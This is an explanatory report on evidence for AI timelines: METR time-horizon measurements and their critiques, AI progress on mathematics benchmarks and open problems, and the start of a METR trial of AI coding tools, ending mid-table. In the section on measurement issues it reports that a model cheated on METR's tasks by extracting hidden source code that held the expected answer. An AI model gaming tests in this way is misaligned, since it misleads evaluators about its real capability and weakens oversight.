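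METR first paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Then an AI agent, meaning a model plus software that lets it use tools, tried each task about eight times, and METR marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, a computer fitted a logistic curve to each model's record:

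probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted to the results. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 should pass about 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

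A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. For very long tasks, METR has in mind work like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones. Solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split that work between them.

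### Seven months, four months or three

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). METR (2026) switched in January to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, which had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The long-run doubling time stayed near seven months, but recent progress looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

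| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

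The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be slightly high, because METR later corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%. The Mythos figure is at the limit of what the tasks could measure. When METR added that model in May to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of estimates, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

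In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart for METR with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The increase from 16 hours in spring to 40 in September is 1.3 doublings, each taking a little under four months. The two doubling times come from different sets of tasks, so they could easily have disagreed more.

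Short-timeline readers mostly cared that growth had sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and took this as a sign that AGI might be about three years away. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so growth hadn't slowed by November.

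Others with short timelines had been less impressed by the same chart. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons were growing perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. But there had been no very large jump, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

### From sixteen hours to a working year

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings away.

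| Doubling time | Months until a one-month horizon | Months until a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 | 49 |
| 4 months | 14 | 28 |
| 89 days | 10 | 20 |

A one-month horizon would arrive between early 2027 and spring 2028, counting from May 2026. Kwa and colleagues originally projected mid-2028 to mid-2031, so even the slow rate now gives a date at the early end of their range.

The forecast depends about as much on the starting horizon as on the growth rate. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, a one-month horizon is 30 months away at the slow rate and 17 months away at the four-month doubling rate. If it was 55 hours, the waits are 11 and 6 months.

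Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR on the measure's limits, says there is also a good argument that horizons should grow faster than exponentially. By most definitions, AGI could handle a project of any length that people can, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if AGI ever arrives, growth must become faster than exponential first.

That doesn't establish when the trend will bend, though. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year after 21 months and becomes infinite after 40. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer, the horizon reaches a working year after 38 months and never becomes infinite. The two paths reach their third doubling after about a year, only about two and a half months apart, and the error bars on a single model are much wider than that.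 Kwa points out that changing only the assumption about doubling times can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050 in the AI Futures Project's timelines model. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but that comparison predates most of the recent models.

It is also unclear what a one-month horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, while most projects that last months involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job unsupervised. Results on METR's tasks don't distinguish between these two cases.

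### What a 50% success rate is worth

Gary Marcus has complained that people who cite the task-length chart tend to leave out that it covers software tasks and uses a 50% success threshold. That success rate would be too low in most jobs.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple way to convert a horizon to a higher standard. Ord supposes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, halving with each additional horizon's worth of work:

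probability of success = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a quarter of 32-hour tasks. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability p, multiply the horizon by log₂(1/p):

| Required success rate | Longest task, for a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |

Ord's formula may overstate the 80% horizon. It puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured it at between a quarter and a sixth. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

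METR's results also suggest that bad luck during a run isn't the main cause of failure. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, so under Ord's model it would have about an even chance of passing any two-hour task. With six attempts at each task, it would pass all six on only about one task in 64. Instead, it always passed about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed another third. Someone who knows which tasks it always passes can delegate them quite safely, while rerunning it on the ones it always fails wastes money.

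A low success rate matters less when results are easy to check. A programmer with good automatic tests can discard bad attempts, but a hospital usually can't. So the 50% figure is more relevant to a forecast about automating AI research than to one about the whole economy. Kwa warns that even in research, doubling the horizon doesn't double the automation, because an agent that fails half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

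Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. At that rate, models reach a given length at 80% about 14 to 18 months after they reach it at 50%. Nobody knows whether the 99% horizon is growing as fast. Measuring it would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would have a measured 99% horizon of zero.

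### What the longer tasks cost

Ord has also argued that companies achieved much of the gain by spending more and more on inference compute for each task. If so, the trend could stall when further spending was no longer worth the cost. The chart would not show that point approaching, because it plots only success.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the cost of running AI agents had stayed near 3% of what a person would cost for the same work. This is compatible with Ord's observation that the cost per task is rising, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, a one-hour task costs $100 for the programmer or $3 for computing, and a 16-hour task costs $1,600 or $48.

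For timelines, the ratio of the agent's cost to the programmer's seems more important than the dollar amount. At 3%, an agent could become ten times as expensive and still cost less than a third as much as the programmer. But this comparison leaves out failures and supervision. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, which brings the computing cost of a 16-hour task to $96. If the programmer also spends an hour checking each attempt, that adds $200. Computing is then less than a third of the $296 total, and cheaper chips would do little to reduce the cost of checking.

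### The people and the stopwatch

The best-known critical essay, Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (2026), argues that the human completion times are too unreliable to support the chart. METR's own data contain plenty of evidence for this. In one experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

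METR replies that the horizon is based on how long tasks take a newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelancer, so a 16-hour horizon might correspond to only one to three hours' work for someone who knows the project well. Correcting for this makes horizons much shorter, but a constant correction doesn't change how fast they double. Dividing every horizon by 18 delays each milestone by 17 months if horizons double every four months, and by 29 months if they double every seven.

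Errors in the lengths of the long tasks are a more serious problem, because they could distort the recent trend. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and METR estimated the lengths of the others. In a later analysis, METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have been overestimated, which probably inflates the best models' horizons. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

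Another bias instead lowers METR's horizon estimates. METR ignores failed human attempts, although a person giving up after ten hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a few tasks. About 15% of the task set is public, so a model might have seen some solutions in training. Leaving those tasks out changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and the model is generally good at that kind of problem, so METR suspects noise more than leakage.

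The shape of the fitted curve also affects the horizon estimate. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the logistic formula can fit these failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record.

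In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models made the easier increase mostly in 2023 and 2024, which could make progress in those years look better than it was.

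Comparing two models on either side of that stretch shows how much all this matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour one a year later, a doubling every 3.3 months. Using only the private tasks lowers the later figure to about 7 hours and raises the doubling time to 4.2 months. Adding METR's correction for badly estimated task lengths lowers the horizon further, to 5 hours and 20 minutes, and raises the doubling time to 5 months. That is much slower than the headline rate but still faster than a doubling every seven months.

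ErnestScribbler's results were similar. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time could be wrong if stronger programmers tended to attempt the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look too short. Only METR has the data to test for this bias.

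Cheating has since made the measurement harder. METR (2026) began testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

### From tidy tasks to real work

METR never claimed that the horizon applied to all work. When it used the same method in other fields, it found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely in length. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

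The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau. This is probably the paper's most useful result for someone with short timelines, because it suggests that progress on messy work is following the same trend with a delay. A sceptic can reply that even METR's messiest tasks were scored automatically, unlike a lot of real work. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole.

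The November update included tasks that are harder to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised. But the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both camps can cite these results, but there are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

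Models look less capable in actual workplaces than on the chart. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down, even as time horizons were rising. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR hadn't measured those models' horizons directly, so Naam inferred them from scores on Epoch AI's index.

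A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If it stayed constant, real work would lag METR's chart by 20 months if horizons double every four months, or by about three years if they double every seven. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. That is a more serious problem, because if it continues, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend won't produce a reliable forecast about jobs.

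There are two reasons for caution about it. Some employee requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If these made up a fifth of requests, the 80% horizon would be zero however good the model was. People also hand over harder work as they come to trust their tools, which would make progress look slow even if the models were improving quickly. A company could avoid the second problem by giving each new model the same set of real assignments, but somebody would still have to judge the results. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on this kind of task to remain difficult to establish.

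## From Olympiad gold to open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is much easier to grade than most office work. Many problems have a single number as the answer, and a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones. In late 2024, the best AI models solved about 2% of FrontierMath, then a new set of very hard problems. Two years later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. By then the camps were arguing less about whether AI could do mathematics than about whether the skill would carry over to anything else.

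### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write several hundred unpublished problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate level to problems for an advanced graduate student, and the fourth is research mathematics. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored 25%. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. As with the ARC puzzles, the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced. Epoch AI had also used a newer set of problems.

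By then people had another reason to distrust the 25% score. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, replying to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, called the secrecy a mistake and said the contract had forbidden disclosure until around o3's launch. In *bruce's shortform*, the forum writer bruce pointed out that the holdout set didn't exist yet, so nobody could use it to check the score. OpenAI denied that it had used the problems to guide o3's development.

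Later evidence gives little sign that access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in the first three tiers whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the fourth tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the fourth tier had only 20 held-out problems, too few to detect anything but a large advantage.

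Errors in the answers probably mattered more. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 removals made the following month. The best score rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. If a third of the old answers were wrong and models never matched them, a score of 40% on all the problems was equivalent to 60% on the sound ones. In that case, the 2025 models were better than their scores suggested, and the rise in 2026 was less sudden than it appeared.

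### Gold medals and the demand for proofs

FrontierMath grades only final answers, and a model can reach a correct number by a bad argument. In spring 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich had models write full proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Most scored under 5%, which sceptics took as a sign that the models had been guessing answers well.

That objection lasted about four months. In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by earning full marks on five of the six problems. The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its proofs, so its grading was less independent.

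The sixth problem asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be laid on a 2,025-by-2,025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, while the natural approach of leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 4,048. On a 4-by-4 grid, leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six tiles, but a pinwheel of four dominoes around a central 2-by-2 tile takes only five in total. A solver has to find the better pattern and then prove that no other pattern uses fewer tiles, and neither model managed this.

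In a response quoted by Willison (2025), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, noted that good research takes months or years. He listed what might still stop AI from doing it alone: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He added that some of these might already have been solved. The list is useful because he wrote it before AI had done much research, and because only part of it has proved correct.

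### Are the ideas new?

Research-level tests followed quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, which gave entrants a week in February 2026 to have their models answer ten questions from the organisers' own research. The organisers had kept their solutions secret, so a model couldn't find the answers online. They were impressed with how the models did.

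Sceptics now doubted that the models had new ideas. Haggstrom's *A paradigm shift in mathematics* quotes at length from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers's account of how this doubt changed. At first, many AI "solutions" to problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős were already in the literature. Then models began finding easy arguments that people had missed. When an argument looked clever, experts could usually still find a precedent for it. "Little by little the laughter has become quieter," Gowers wrote. He also observed that plenty of good human mathematics consists of putting known things together.

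In Gowers's own trial, GPT-5.5 Pro took under two hours to produce what he judged a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis, though the work relied heavily on a student's earlier ideas. Other results relied less on earlier ideas. Nature (2026) reported that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists.

Then came a series of much bigger problems:

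| 2026 | Problem | Open since | AI involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | A model used at Anthropic |
| September | Navier–Stokes | 19th century (a prize problem since 2000) | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| October | Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic |

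The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than n, but OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed his limit. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who read the model's full output, credited it with patience and a huge stock of techniques. The model persisted with an approach that might have seemed a waste of time to most people, who had tried to prove Erdős right.

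The next day, Gary Marcus posted a response, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, which included an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Marcus called the result clearly impressive but objected that outsiders had "a numerator but not a denominator", because nobody had said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

Two months later, the Jacobian conjecture, about when a system of polynomials can be inverted, was settled on a Sunday afternoon. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*.

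### Counting the failures

Marcus's complaint was fair in May, but later figures partly answered it. OpenAI published ten more solutions in August, and theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. For the far larger October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems posed. Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

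The success rate was only 6%, but each success solved a problem that had defeated experts, and the failures were cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of a result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each of the 372 results cost about $1,000 to $11,000 including failures, much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

Epoch AI has since tried to measure AI's success rate on a fixed set of open problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August, gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem, and accepted only Lean proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). By the end of October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI.

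The 3% score that sceptics can cite comes from a very demanding test. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, and AI had already solved many of the easier ones on the list. A mathematician given 72 hours per problem could easily have solved none.

### What AI added to Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. With the density set to 1, the main one is

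∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The term (u·∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a small space. The term νΔu describes friction, which spreads it out again. The prize question was whether the speed at some point can become infinite despite this friction. A "blowup" of this kind would settle the question even with an outside force, provided the force was smooth.

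Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already worked out most of the approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they built a solution from infinitely many well-behaved layers that together produced a blowup. The difficulty was that each layer used a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. A simpler example is a sum of waves in which each wave is half as high and twice as frequent as the one before. The heights shrink fast enough for the waves to add up to a definite curve, but every wave is as steep as the last, so the curve has no definite slope anywhere.

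The AI systems supplied the missing step, a cascade of layers that still blew up but whose combined force was smooth. OpenAI's agents exchanged almost 5 million messages over 88 hours, which cost several million dollars. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

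The agents did something experts had wanted to do but hadn't managed, within a programme that people had invented. That answers the objection that AI only solves neglected problems, though it doesn't show that AI would have thought of the cascade.

OpenAI had started after hearing rumours of rival work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. An argument over credit followed. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, thought the controversy had encouraged colleagues who still considered AI overhyped.

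Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had raised a different worry on 3 September, five days before the announcement. He used Navier–Stokes as an example of how an AI solution could damage a field (Tao, 2026, *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*). A company might run an enormous private search, solve the problem, and add almost nothing to what mathematicians understand.

### Proofs that nobody has understood

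A month later, mathematicians had hundreds of proofs they didn't understand. The most striking was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method guarantees about 88% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that improving on this is NP-hard, which almost certainly means no fast algorithm can do it.

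Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, but she also found that it introduced a "completely new bizarre code", an encoding method unlike the two specialists normally used.

This is the best evidence against the claim that AI only recombines known ideas. Other results in the same release looked less original. One showed that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are spread out, do not occur in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues considered this result unprecedented but described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They also found that only 21% of the results in the October release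 were counterexamples, so most did not repeat the unit distance success.

The Riemann hypothesis goes further and puts all the zeros that matter on a single line. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result allowed the standard estimate of that number to be off by up to about 100 trillion, while the Riemann hypothesis reduces this to about 100 million.

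Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the steps. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

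Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains a deep new idea. Tao had said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or an unsuspected link between two old kinds. Williams also mentions a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. If both proofs are right, mathematicians can compare their ideas.

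Marcus objected that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the proof or, as far as he had heard, found new techniques in it. But he wrote this two days after the release, too soon for the lack of either to count as evidence. He also repeated Alpöge's claim that the proof was 250,000 pages long, which Alpöge then admitted was a joke. Landymore (2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge suspects most of those are unnecessary.

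Sceptics had also pointed to the choice of problem in advance. kubuondr (2026), a postdoctoral mathematician in Madrid, recalled mathematicians saying in mid-2026 that AI could carry out research but not decide its direction. None of the famous results tests this, because people posed all the problems. AI may be poor at finding good questions, or the companies may not have asked it to look for them.

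### Who deserves the credit?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but attributed much of it to Alpöge's guidance over several months, to Lean, and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people built. Lean is a symbolic program, and Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods.

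Marcus had made a similar case in 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, after language models performed better when allowed to run Python code. A commenter in the discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* replied that if a Python interpreter counted as a win for Marcus, the AI companies had been winning since 2022. Another defended him, arguing that the industry's leaders had spent years denying that symbols were needed.

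Both have a point, but if any language model with a calculator counts as neurosymbolic, the theory is almost impossible to refute. A more useful version would predict that language models stall in mathematics without symbolic tools. The Olympiad results count against that. In 2024, DeepMind's system used Lean and reached silver standard, taking up to three days on one problem. In 2025, both gold-standard models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Newport, in an email included in Marcus's own post, likewise said the real technical news of the unit distance result was that a model had succeeded without the intricate software earlier systems needed.

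Human guidance can't explain all the results either. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI got most of the October results by giving one prompt to one agent. Marcus was right about how Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis, but AI solved most of the other problems differently.

Symbolic tools may still have been essential during training, when Lean could have marked millions of practice proofs. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to tell. Marcus (2026) complained about the lack of disclosure in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, writing that the system could be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever".

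The clearest evidence for hybrids comes from outside mathematics. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of blocks in the right order. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks and 78% of the time on a four-block version it hadn't seen before. The better of the two purely neural robot models tested succeeded 34% of the time with three blocks, and both failed completely with four. Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built their hybrid specifically for this task.

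### From checkable work to everything else

In February 2025 a commenter on *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* joked that Marcus would one day complain that AI had solved only five of the six open Millennium Prize Problems. AI has now solved two. But Marcus's main objection came before these results. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and Litt's list from July 2025 included unclear rewards. Of the abilities sceptics said were missing, working without clear rewards is the one on which two years of results have shown little progress.

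Some argue that mathematics offers an almost unlimited supply of verifiable rewards, while medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean or mathlib. Nobody can run a hiring decision a million times to see which choice was best. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose victory over Kasparov led to little else. Newport argues that if a model were brilliant in some general way, its maker would show it doing something more lucrative than pure mathematics.

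Newport's clue is weak, since a company that wants to impress outsiders has a good reason to choose a field where outsiders can check the result. The Deep Blue comparison is partly right, but Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and runs a shop, though not very well.

People with short timelines have two better arguments. First, a model can't use a check on the finished proof to decide which of a thousand unpromising ideas to pursue for the next hour. A model that solves hard problems must therefore have learned something about planning and judgement, which are needed everywhere. The October results also count against one item on Litt's list, since the models found in about three hours what would have taken people months. Second, timelines may be short even if AI stays bad at messy work such as planning a wedding. Williams points out that improving AI models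 seems to involve similar mathematical optimisation. If so, skill in mathematics and code could speed up AI research directly, as in *AI 2027*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky considered the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. Naming it beforehand makes it a fairer test than a result picked afterwards, but it tests mathematical ability. People who believe that mathematical skill carries over widely to other fields and people who believe it hardly carries over at all could both have expected AI to prove it. A proof is therefore weak evidence about transfer, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, and proofs of ten more famous theorems wouldn't change that much.

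Some work in mathematics can't be checked by a program, such as explaining a proof to other people, and the models did this badly. Moshkovitz couldn't follow the Unique Games paper unaided, Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and Alpöge gave up on producing a readable version of the Riemann proof. Even in the field where the models are strongest, their skill at finding arguments didn't transfer to the closely related task of writing them down clearly.

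The companies may not have tried very hard to make the papers readable, since they wanted to announce a correct proof. When Moshkovitz asked Astra to state the main properties of one part of the construction, it gave her sensible versions by combining claims from across the paper. If the next large batch of proofs is still unreadable after the companies have trained for clarity, Marcus's position will be much stronger.

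## Controlled trials of AI coding tools

Programming, like mathematics, is easy to check automatically. It is also a common job, so researchers can test whether AI's skill at it helps people at work. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

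### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a METR study of 16 developers recruited from large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided which tasks the developer could use AI on. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and no generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their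 screens, and they reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Including the forecast adjusts for differences in task difficulty. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. Adjusting for this reduces the slowdown to 19%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

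Nearly everyone had expected the opposite, including 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists whom METR asked for predictions. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average answers and the result come to:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 62 |
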